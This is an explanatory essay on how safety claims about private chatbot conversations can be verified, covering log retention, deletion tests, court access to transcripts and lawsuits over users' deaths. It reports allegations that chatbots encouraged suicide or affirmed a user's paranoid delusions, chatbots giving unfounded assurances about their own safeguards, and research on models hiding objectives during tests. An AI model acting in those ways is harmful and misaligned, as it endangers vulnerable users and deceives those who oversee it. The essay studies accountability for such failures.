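# Verifying AI safety claims about private chatbot conversations

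## What it means to verify a safety claim about a private conversation

Companies that run AI chatbots tell the public that their products behave safely, and some of these claims concern users who are suicidal, ill or in danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The evidence for claims about chatbots lies in private sessions, which are conversations between a user and an AI system that no outside party observes while they happen. The provider, the company that runs the system, holds the records, so the party making the claim usually has the only complete set of evidence about it.

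### Three claims in one sentence

Take a sentence that any provider might publish: "our model responds safely to people in crisis." It can mean at least three things.

A safety claim may be about a rate across many sessions, such as the claim that a high share of people in crisis who wrote to the model got the response the provider intended. Testing this requires definitions of a crisis and a safe response, and a count over all sessions or over a sample that nobody picked for its results. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has published figures of this kind. If a million sessions involve a person in crisis and the model responds as intended in 99.9% of them, it fails in a thousand. An outsider who runs 300 test conversations and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%, so there could still be up to about ten thousand failures in those million sessions.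 Even that assumes the test conversations resemble the real ones.

The same sentence may be a case claim, a statement about what happened in one particular session. The evidence for it is the transcript (the text of the messages exchanged), plus some reason to think it is complete and unaltered. Rates are of little help here, because a model that responds as intended 99.9% of the time may still have failed this user. One bad session is also consistent with that rate.

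Or the provider may mean that it had a safeguard in place and that it ran, which is a process claim. A common safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as signs of suicide risk. A classifier can score a message without changing anything on the user's screen, so the transcript may not show that it ran. Any record of it would be in the log, which contains everything the provider records about a session, including data the user never sees, such as safety flags.

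Google made all three kinds of claim in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, published in March 2026. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide, had sued the company, alleging that its chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusion and encouraged his death. Google wrote that its models "generally perform well in these types of challenging conversations" (a rate claim), that it builds safeguards in consultation with medical and mental health professionals (a process claim), and that Gemini had told Jonathan Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times" (a case claim).

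These claims differ in how easily they could be shown to be wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. The case claim meets that standard, since anyone with the transcripts can check it. A Wall Street Journal reporter did, in a story republished by To Vima, and found a couple of moments in the final conversation when Gemini directed Gavalas to a suicide hotline. On several earlier occasions, Gemini reminded him that it was a language model, but the role play then resumed. These findings are compatible with Google's sentence about the hotline, but they leave open whether the sessions were safe. "Generally perform well" is much harder to refute, because it comes with no number and no definition of performing well. Google's statement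 that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm is also hard to refute, because almost any failure would be compatible with that intent.

The father also makes a process claim. Fortune (2026) quotes his complaint as saying that "no self-harm detection was triggered" when his son needed protection. Transcripts cannot show whether this is true, but Google's log might. Fortune also noted that Google's statement linked to an outside evaluation in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm scenarios. Gavalas had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that result is very weak evidence of how the model behaved in his sessions.

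OpenAI has answered a case claim in a similar way. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to reduce her medication before she died. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, and argued that newer models are better at spotting situations that need urgent attention. Newer models may well be better at this, but the parents' allegation concerns the older version.

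### Who sees what

Seven parties have some view of a private session, and the table shows what each can usually see. Law, contract or chance can change this in a particular case.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it normally cannot see | Claims it can best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The transcript of their own sessions | The log; anyone else's sessions | Case |
| Provider | Transcripts and logs of every session it has kept | What the user did after closing the chat | All three, about itself |
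| Family | Whatever the user left on a device or in an account | The log; sessions the user deleted | Case |
| Court | What the two sides hand over in one dispute | Sessions of people outside the dispute | Case, and process for that case |
| Regulator | Documents and answers that the law lets it demand | Sessions as they happen | Process |
| Researcher | Replies to test messages; transcripts that users donate | Sessions of everyone else | Rate, for the sessions tested |
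| Public | Company statements, news reports, court filings | The records beneath any of these | None unaided |

A user can see the conversation but cannot tell whether a classifier flagged the last message. Asking the chatbot does not help. When Gavalas asked Gemini about its guardrails, it replied that safeguards were in place, according to transcripts that the Journal reviewed. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) put similar questions to chatbots from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and cautioned that chatbots are not built to give verified information about their own systems. Their answers are plausible text that reflects how the company trained the model to talk about safeguards, and may or may not match what is running.

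Families tend to learn of these conversations late. About two weeks after his son died, Joel Gavalas searched his son's computer and found chatbot conversations that filled some 2,000 printed pages. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI in 2025, also found the 16-year-old's chats after he died. The Straits Times article *US parents sue Google after their teen daughter discussed suicidal thoughts* covers a North Carolina case in which the daughter is alive. Her parents allege that the 13-year-old had written to Google's AI tools about suicide for months on a school laptop before the school notified them. Google said it was reviewing the claims and had worked with medical professionals on features that connect young people with support.

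The public has the least information and does not always know whom to ask. For the four-company comparison, Aaronson searched the companies' websites in December 2025 and found that none disclosed who was accountable for responsible AI.

### Posts, planes and chats

A chatbot session is closer to the private parts of social media, such as direct messages and the ranking systems that choose what each person sees, than to a post. Anyone who sees a post can save it or show it to a reporter, and two researchers who open it read the same words. To study the private parts, outsiders have needed special arrangements. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes one, a joint project of Twitter, Microsoft and the US, French and New Zealand governments that was to let civil society researchers audit the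 companies' recommender systems through PySyft, an existing software library.

A plane crash is easier to investigate independently than a death that follows a long series of chatbot sessions. A crash is hard to miss, and it leaves a flight recorder built to survive the impact. In most countries a public body, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, has the legal power to take charge of the wreckage and the recorder, so the airline does not control the evidence. After a death that follows chatbot use, there may be no outward sign that a chatbot was involved, and the fullest record sits on the provider's servers. In the cases above, relatives and their lawyers started the investigation.

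Brundage and colleagues (2026) point out that cars, aeroplanes and food supply chains often get more rigorous independent scrutiny than AI does, and that in many cases this scrutiny began only after major disasters.

An investigator also cannot re-run the event. A language model usually chooses each piece of its reply with some randomness, so the same message can get two different answers. The reply also depends on everything earlier in the conversation, and sometimes on what the system has stored about the user. The product around the model changes too, which the 2026 paper calls configuration drift. A provider may swap one safety classifier for another, relax a filter's threshold, or route some users to a different model at certain times of day, all without replacing the main model. Someone who types a dead person's last message into the same product a month later and gets a sensible reply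 learns something about the product that month, but not how it replied to the person who died.

That leaves the original record, but the party whose conduct is in question keeps that record. Bluemke and colleagues describe a general "edit problem", in which a recipient cannot tell whether whoever stored a piece of information changed it before passing it on. Even a provider that has altered nothing cannot easily prove it.

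### Trust, and where it goes

Trust-based assurance means accepting a safety claim because the provider makes it, while verification-based assurance means accepting it because someone other than the provider could have found it false. Verification requires that a false claim would have run a real risk of exposure, but not that anyone checked every session. In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues observe that people who board aeroplanes trust the manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. A footnote adds that then-recent crashes show this arrangement to be imperfect. Families have begun to ask courts for something similar. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, want restrictions on minors' access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified, as LBCI reported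 in *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

A claim can also come with plenty of evidence and still rest on trust. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence, however sound, does not support the step to the claim. They stress that a fragile claim may be true. They worry mainly about claims that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests cannot verify such claims, because a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same results as a model without one. They consider these tests often adequate for narrower properties. Most claims about crisis responses concern narrower properties, but many are still fragile under this definition. For example,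 outsiders cannot reproduce a provider's internal failure rate, and a count of hotline referrals does not show that a session was safe.

Seth and Sankarapu also distinguish what satisfies the law from what can feasibly be verified. A provider can comply with a statute using its own documents and attestations even if an independent party cannot check the claims in them.

The two kinds of assurance differ in degree, because every check depends on something else that readers must trust. Suppose a provider reports that its model responded as intended in 99% of crisis sessions, and an independent audit (an examination by a body the provider does not control, with access the public lacks) confirms the figure. Readers no longer have to trust the provider's arithmetic, but they have to trust the auditor, who relied on the provider to hand over all the sessions and on a classifier to identify those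 that involved a crisis. If the classifier missed people who never used an alarming word, the 99% covers only the easy cases. Better hardware could remove one of these dependencies. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running, could show that the counting program was the agreed one, though readers would then also have to trust the company that made the chip.

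*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026, defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with a system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor aims to rule out deliberate deception by the company. According to the proposal, the top two levels were not yet feasible when it was published.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the recursive oversight problem, in which an overseer with access to sensitive information could also misuse it, so somebody has to watch the overseer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a related worry about public life. A Metapsychology review of her book *A Question of Trust* describes an "infinite regress of inspectors" and reports her view that intense inspection creates new pressures to deceive. For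 chatbots, the pressure to deceive seems to me the more serious problem. If auditors count hotline referrals, providers have a reason to produce them whether or not they help the person reading them.

The regress is less damaging than it sounds, because verification doesn't require a final inspector whom everyone trusts completely. Moving trust from a company defending a lawsuit to a body with no stake in the result is already an improvement. Spreading trust over several parties also helps, because they would all have to be wrong, or lying, in the same direction.

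### The cost of looking

Letting outsiders read the conversations would help verify safety claims, but users have reason to object. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 US users of ChatGPT. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than said so of email or social media posts, and nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT. Each respondent also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, with varying recipients, purposes and terms. Consent, anonymisation and removing identifying details made sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, even though the purposes included studying the risks of AI to society. These are stated attitudes to hypothetical scenarios, and a survey of this size could have missed a small effect.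 Still, safety researchers should not expect users to accept sharing conversations with them more readily than with advertisers just because their motives are better.

Providers already have the conversations. A Stanford study, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), found that leading AI companies use them for training. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, examined five providers and accepted as genuine their commitments not to sell user data. But he found that they under-disclose their sharing with vendors, some of it for safety auditing, so users typically cannot assess who may gain access. Privacy therefore protects users against outsiders more reliably than against the provider. It is a real reason to keep outsiders away from the records, and the law increasingly supports it, but it also suits companies that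 want to avoid scrutiny.

Privacy and verification conflict most for the people whom safety claims concern most. Trask and colleagues write that privacy "exists in tension with verification", and they illustrate this with a driver's licence. A bar only needs to know that a customer is old enough, but a birth date cut out of the card proves nothing, so the customer shows the name, address and photograph too. The problem is worse with a crisis transcript. To judge whether a hotline referral came at the right moment, a checker has to read what the person wrote just before it, which may be something they had told nobody else. Once the checker has a copy, nothing technical prevents further copies. A teenager may also have turned to a chatbot to keep something from the family who would later want to see the record.

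Trask and colleagues think the trade-off is less fundamental than it appears. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. A classifier that reports only how often a model failed would work similarly. But the dog's trainers had to know what was in some of the bags before anyone relied on it, and a classifier for crisis sessions likewise needs to be tested on conversations that somebody has read.

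## What records a conversation leaves and how long they last

Providers keep different parts of a session's log for different lengths of time, so anyone who checks a claim months later can use only the parts that still exist.

### The layers of a log

The transcript is the easiest record to get. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people with personal ChatGPT accounts can request a ZIP file of their chats and "other relevant account data", which can take up to seven days to arrive. If they request it in the app's settings, the download link lasts 24 hours and works only while they are signed in to the same account. The export does not recover deleted chats. People who use ChatGPT through an employer's Business or Enterprise workspace cannot export their chats this way and have to ask the workspace owner.

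Each message also has a time, and each reply comes from a particular version of a model. The time shows whether a hotline referral came before or after the message that called for it, and the version shows which published test results, if any, apply to the session. ChatGPT exports have in the past included a time and a model label for many messages, but OpenAI does not promise either in its export instructions or mention safety data there.

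The model named on the screen may not be the one that replied. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions. If a provider routed messages about suicide in the same way, an outsider who tested the model named on the screen would be testing a different model from the one that answered those messages.

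A model's input also includes text that the user did not write. Providers put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the first message, and the product may add material from elsewhere. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the data Google collects around a chat, including the model's thinking steps, chat summaries, the device's general location and the content of web pages. Google warns that when people use Gemini in Chrome, the model might use page content they cannot see. Google logs that content temporarily and leaves it out of the activity history that users can open.

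Saved memory is another hidden input. Many chatbots store facts about a user and use them in later sessions, but users can see only some of those facts. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people, gave each about 83 personal details, and mentioned those details in ordinary conversations with five products. They then deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place. ChatGPT had stored at least 67 of the 83 details, but its memory page displayed only about 33. Gemini and Copilot displayed none, although both could still answer questions about some of the details. A family that reads the memory page may therefore see only part of what the chatbot had stored about their relative.

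Safety systems add records of their own, such as classifier scores. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also described "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that the company keeps these notes "only for a limited time", but doesn't give the limit or mention any way for users to read them. In a dispute, a summary written before a bad reply could be important evidence that the system had already detected a risk.

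People at the company or its contractors may also have read the conversation. Google's reviewers judge whether replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, so a provider may hold a written opinion that a particular reply was harmful. Alerts sent to an emergency contact or the police are the only part of a log that routinely ends up with someone else, and the provider cannot delete the recipient's copy.

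### How long each layer lasts

The rules in the table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for business customers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and Google's notice, as they stood between June and November 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
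| Deleted chat | Leaves the account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Leaves the account at once and Anthropic's systems within 30 days | Leaves the account, but copies that human reviewers have seen last up to 3 years |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (the rule for business accounts) | 72 hours |
| Chat that safety systems flag | Longer if security or the law requires; no figure | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Longer if security or the law requires; no figure |
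| Model training | The user can switch it off | If the user allows it, copies without identifying details for up to 5 years | Happens while the "Keep activity" setting is on |

All three companies reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons, and a court can order a provider to stop deleting it, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times.

Small choices by the user can greatly change how long a record lasts. If Jonathan Gavalas had used Gemini's temporary chats, Google's 72-hour retention period would have ended long before his father searched the computer, unless the company had saved a copy elsewhere. Pressing the thumbs-down button can make records last longer, because Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. If Google's staff have reviewed a user's feedback, the company keeps it and the related conversation for up to three years.

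Anthropic keeps a chat longer when an automated classifier judges that it broke the company's usage policy. If the classifier misses a conversation, the user can delete it and the text disappears within 30 days. An auditor would need those missed conversations to measure how often the classifier fails. It is also far from clear that confiding suicidal thoughts breaks any policy, so even a classifier that works perfectly might not trigger the longer period. When the classifier does flag a chat, its score can outlast the text by five years. The score still shows that the classifier flagged the chat, but without the text nobody can judge whether it was right.

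Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, and it keeps these copies for three years. This protects the user, but a relative who asks for the account's data would not get the copies, even while Google still has them.

Companion apps, which offer a character to talk to, tend to be vaguer than general assistants about what they keep and for how long. In January 2026, Character.AI began archiving chats from 2022 that had been inactive for six months, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users could restore them at any time. An automated assessment of the company's July 2026 privacy policy by Terms.Law (2026) found no general way to opt out of training and advised users to treat every message as retained. The company may also keep a character running after its creator deletes their account, if the creator had made it available to others.

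Finding the rule that applies takes work. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), the Stanford study cited earlier on leading companies training on users' chats, King, Klyman and colleagues had to read at least six separate policies for OpenAI alone. They found that some of the six companies they studied kept chat data indefinitely. They read the policies in May 2025, and several of the rules in the table are newer. An investigator needs the rules that were in force on the day of the session, which may no longer be on the company's website.

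### Sessions that leave the provider little or nothing

Some developers publish their model files, which anyone with a good enough computer can download and use offline. The developer does not receive these conversations, so it has no log and cannot count how often the model fails. The only record is whatever the chat program saved on the machine, which may be nothing. The developer's classifiers do not run either, unless the user installs them. If an app on the user's computer connects to a model running elsewhere, the company running the model can keep a log. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores transcripts of some business customers' sessions in desktop apps for six years by default.

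Keeping messages unreadable to the provider is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app, because a language model has to work on readable text, while a messaging app only has to carry text that can stay encrypted from one phone to the other. One solution is to run the model inside sealed hardware. Another is to discard the readable text after each reply and save the chat in an encrypted form that only the user can unlock. Proton, a Swiss encrypted email company, saves chats with its assistant Lumo this way. Its servers still handle readable text while the model is answering, so users have to trust the company not to copy it. If a user dies without leaving a password, neither the family nor a court can get a readable transcript from the provider.

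Under a zero-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and replies after it sends the reply. These contracts are for businesses that connect their own software to the model, and Anthropic excludes all of its consumer plans from them. Even under such a contract, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

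Suppose a start-up builds a counselling app on such a contract. The start-up may have full transcripts of the conversations, but the company that made the model has no record of them except what its systems flagged. Users might not know which company that is. If the model company publishes a failure rate for its own chatbot, the figure does not cover the app's users.

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI changed who holds these records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it required that all prompts and replies be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses in finance, health care and law objected. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model. By September Anthropic had offered eligible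 customers temporary zero retention and was preparing a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. OpenAI had announced a similar design in August, in which its automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests but its staff see only the category and severity of an alert. In both designs the customer holds the full text, so an outside auditor would have to ask each customer separately.

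### Do deleted chats disappear?

Jarin and colleagues also tested the delete buttons in June and July 2026. They deleted both the chat history and the saved memory on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, then waited 48 hours. They then asked for each detail directly ("Do you remember my...?") and tried to draw it out with indirect requests. They had chosen unusual details that were unlikely to be guessed.

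All five products still revealed some details after the memory was cleared. On the accounts that had held ordinary conversations, ChatGPT gave the right detail in reply to 26.7% of the direct questions, Copilot to 23.8%, Replika to 13.4% and Claude to 0.6%. Gemini gave none, though it revealed a few details under indirect requests. Some of the details concerned mental health and self-harm. With the chats deleted but the memory intact, ChatGPT's figure had been 35.0% and Copilot's 24.8%, so clearing the memory barely changed Copilot's figure. On other accounts, where the researchers had pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", clearing the memory cut Copilot's figure from 33.3% to 1.9%. Such a large difference between the two sets of accounts suggests that something other than the delete button, perhaps the timing, affected the results.

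The study used only two invented people. Language models scored the answers and agreed with human judges 94% to 99% of the time, so a rate as low as Claude's 0.6% could be scoring error. The 48-hour wait was shorter than the 30 days within which OpenAI and Anthropic promise to erase deleted chats from their systems, so the results do not show that either company broke that promise. They show that a deleted conversation can keep affecting replies for at least two days.

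This kind of test can detect a failure to delete but cannot confirm that data was deleted. If a chatbot reveals a detail that the user deleted, the detail was still stored somewhere. If it reveals nothing, the detail may be gone or may remain in a backup that the chatbot does not read. Outsiders cannot tell which, so for now they have to trust the 30-day promise.

### Why nobody can replay the conversation

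Even with a complete transcript, sending the same messages to the same chatbot will almost certainly produce a different reply, because its replies are partly random. If a reply has 200 pieces of text and each has a 90% chance of matching the original, the whole reply would match about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Some software can always pick the likeliest piece instead, but small differences in how busy servers group and process requests can still change the result.

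The transcript also lacks the standing instructions, memories and safety notes that the model received alongside it. Even a temporary chat in ChatGPT can use existing memories if the user leaves personalisation on. An investigator who pastes the messages into a new account gives the model a different input from the one that produced the original replies.

The model that produced a conversation may also become unavailable. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine family's lawsuit, from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company can withdraw a model from its product without destroying it, and software developers can sometimes use the old model for a while longer, but without the chatbot's instructions, memory and filters. Replacements can arrive within months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

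Reruns are still useful if the provider has kept the model and the hidden text. Somebody could restore the conversation to the moment before a harmful reply and generate the next message 1,000 times. If 600 of the new replies were similarly harmful, the original was the model's normal behaviour in that situation. If only three were, the original was a rare failure. But a heavy user who reached 1,000 such moments, each with a 0.3% chance of a harmful reply, would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

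## How a family can find out what happened in a conversation

A family that wants to know what a chatbot told a relative has to reconstruct the conversation from records. The family has to learn that the conversation took place, save the records, get a transcript, check it, and ask for the parts of the log that the transcript leaves out. It needs to do all of this before it can compare the system's behaviour with what the provider promised and ask whether that behaviour contributed to the harm. Several of these steps need the provider's cooperation, and some families have sued to get it.

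### Learning that there was a conversation

A provider has no routine reason to contact the family unless a parent has linked accounts or the user has named an emergency contact. Relatives mostly find out by searching a phone or computer after the death, as the Raine and Gavalas families did. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, had posted some of his chats on YouTube. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes several hours of video on his profile in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT.

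A family that doesn't know which chatbot the person used can check the phone's app list and screen-time record, the inbox for sign-up emails and subscription receipts, and the browser history. This fails if nobody can unlock the phone. It may also fail if the person used ChatGPT in a browser without signing in, which OpenAI allows, because then there is no saved history and no account name to give the company.

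### Saving the records

Speed matters most for anything the user deleted. Mathias Habib's family told LBCI that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later. Nothing suggests that he deleted that conversation. If he had deleted it the same night, OpenAI's 30-day limit on deleted chats would have run out on 29 April, a week after his death.

Relatives can also destroy evidence by accident. Closing the account may schedule its data for deletion, and cancelling the phone number may cut off the login codes they need to export it. Typing anything into the chatbot, even a question about what it said before, may change its saved memory. It is safer to export the account, photograph the memory page and then leave everything alone.

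The next step is to send the provider a letter telling it to keep everything it has on the account, including flags and staff notes. In US courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise it for failing to keep electronic records after that. Police and prosecutors have a quicker option under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 US law on when companies may disclose stored messages. A government agency can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days and can renew the request for another 90. A family can only ask a detective to use this power, and there may be no detective to ask if the police have already closed the case as a suicide.

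In the New York Times's copyright suit, the judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant output, including temporary chats and the replies it generates for business customers' software, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. But the law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample OpenAI later had to hand over left out temporary and deleted chats. A family could therefore win a preservation order and still not see the conversation it was worried about.

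A preservation letter is useful only if the family can identify the account and the right company. It cannot recover anything the provider has already erased, and the family has no way to see whether the provider complied.

### Getting the transcript

Adam Raine's parents already had transcripts when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI says the excerpts in their complaint need more context. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed the 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading of his chat history" shows the chatbot did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so the judge can read them but the public cannot.

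Suzanne Adams's estate had much less to work with. First County Bank, her executor, sued in December 2025 using chats that Soelberg had posted online. According to Collins and colleagues, ChatGPT told him in these chats that he was not mentally ill and affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him. But the public chats contain no specific conversations about killing her or himself. The estate alleges that OpenAI refused to give it the full history, which would include the final days. In a reply that Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* also carried, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said it would review the filings and described its work on recognising distress. It did not address the merits of the allegations.

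The lawyer Jay Edelson represents both the Raines and the Adams estate. He told Courthouse News (*Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*) that the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", a prediction about records his side did not have.

OpenAI said in the Raine case that only the full record is fair, but it held the full record back in the Adams case. This looks inconsistent, though there is a reasonable case for it. The Raines represent the user, whereas the Adams estate represents the person killed by the user, Soelberg, and giving a dead man's private chats to his victim's estate on request might break the law. Even so, in both cases OpenAI could choose how much of the record to use in its own defence, while the Adams estate could use only what Soelberg had chosen to film.

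Soelberg's own estate has a better claim to his chats, and it is suing separately in federal court. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to the Adams suit, but a judge let it go ahead in April 2026 (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*; Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The two families may therefore ask for the same logs in two courts.

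Going through a court takes a long time. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported the grouping, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over evidence they had already requested, but they couldn't file motions to force each other to produce it, which was the main way for a family without the chat logs to get them.

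Grouping the cases also has advantages for families. The lawyers who asked for it argued that the cases involve the same product and even the same version, and that sharing evidence would avoid repeated searches through terabytes of data. Five of the eight cases in their motion were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A group of families might be able to pay for experts to examine OpenAI's internal systems, which a single family could hardly afford.

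The group has grown since. Lanier Law Firm, one of the plaintiffs' firms, counted 19 suits in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers told the judge at a July hearing that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last years. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits from 14 October, including the Habib family's, which the lawyers expect to join the group. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

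### The law on a dead user's data

The Stored Communications Act forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from knowingly disclosing the contents, with some exceptions. For example, a company may disclose them with the consent of the sender or the recipient, or to a government agency in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The Act has no exception for private lawsuits, so American courts have generally refused to let private parties subpoena message contents from a provider. Judges usually tell them to ask the account holder instead, but in these cases the account holder has died.

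How the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for companies that pass messages between people or process data for customers. A chatbot provider could argue that the Act bars disclosure, and a family could answer that the provider is the recipient of the user's messages and so can consent to disclose them. The Act also protects data that a company processes for a customer only if the company has no authority to use the contents for other purposes, and a provider that trains its models on chats uses them for another purpose. A California appeals court used similar reasoning in 2024, in a case where a man accused of killing his brother sought the brother's messages from Snap and Meta. The state's supreme court then agreed to review that decision.

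In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead user's estate can give the consent that the Act requires. John Ajemian died in 2006 without a will. His brother and sister, who administered his estate, asked for his emails, and Yahoo said that the Act prevented it from handing them over. The ruling allowed Yahoo to disclose the emails but did not oblige it to. The court left a lower court to decide whether Yahoo's terms of service entitled it to refuse.

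Most US states, including California, have adopted some version of a 2015 model statute, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Under the act, a choice the dead user made in the provider's own online tool takes priority, followed by instructions in a will or similar document, and then the provider's terms of service. The provider must hand over the contents of messages only if the user consented or a court orders it. Without either, the estate can normally still get a catalogue showing whom the user wrote to and when, along with digital assets that are not messages. The provider need not disclose anything the user deleted.

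This ranking is little help with chatbots. Few wills mention ChatGPT, and in most states people under 18 cannot make a will, so the provider's terms usually apply. Much also depends on whether a transcript counts as the contents of a message, which the estate can get only with consent or a court order, or as something more like a saved document, which the estate can normally get. The drafters finished seven years before ChatGPT existed and did not address this question. A catalogue of dates and times might at least show a family that conversations took place.

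An online tool for choosing who can receive a user's data would solve part of the problem, since the choice made there takes priority over everything else. According to the personal blog veda.ng, OpenAI offers no such tool. Google lets people arrange for others to receive data such as Gmail if an account goes inactive, but its public help pages do not list Gemini's memory among the data that can be shared. Relatives can also ask Google for a dead user's data, which it releases at its own discretion. Facebook users can name a legacy contact, who cannot read their private messages. These arrangements predate chatbots. If a chatbot company withheld private messages in the same way, the family would receive almost nothing, because the service consists entirely of private conversations.

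German law gives families much more access. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a 15-year-old girl could inherit her Facebook account, including her messages. She had been killed by a train in Berlin, and they wanted to know whether it was suicide. The court treated the account as a contract that passes to the heirs like any other, and it compared the messages with letters and diaries. That reasoning seems to cover chatbot accounts too.

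In Britain, data protection law covers only living people, so a family cannot use it to demand a dead relative's chats. In England and Wales, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 lets a coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, order people to produce documents, though enforcing such an order against a company abroad is difficult. When a child has died, the coroner can get around this by asking Ofcom, the communications regulator, which has the power under the Online Safety Act 2023 to demand that an online service disclose what the child saw, how its algorithms brought it to them and what they posted. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, when a coroner notifies Ofcom of a child's death, Ofcom must also tell certain services to preserve the child's data, initially for a year.

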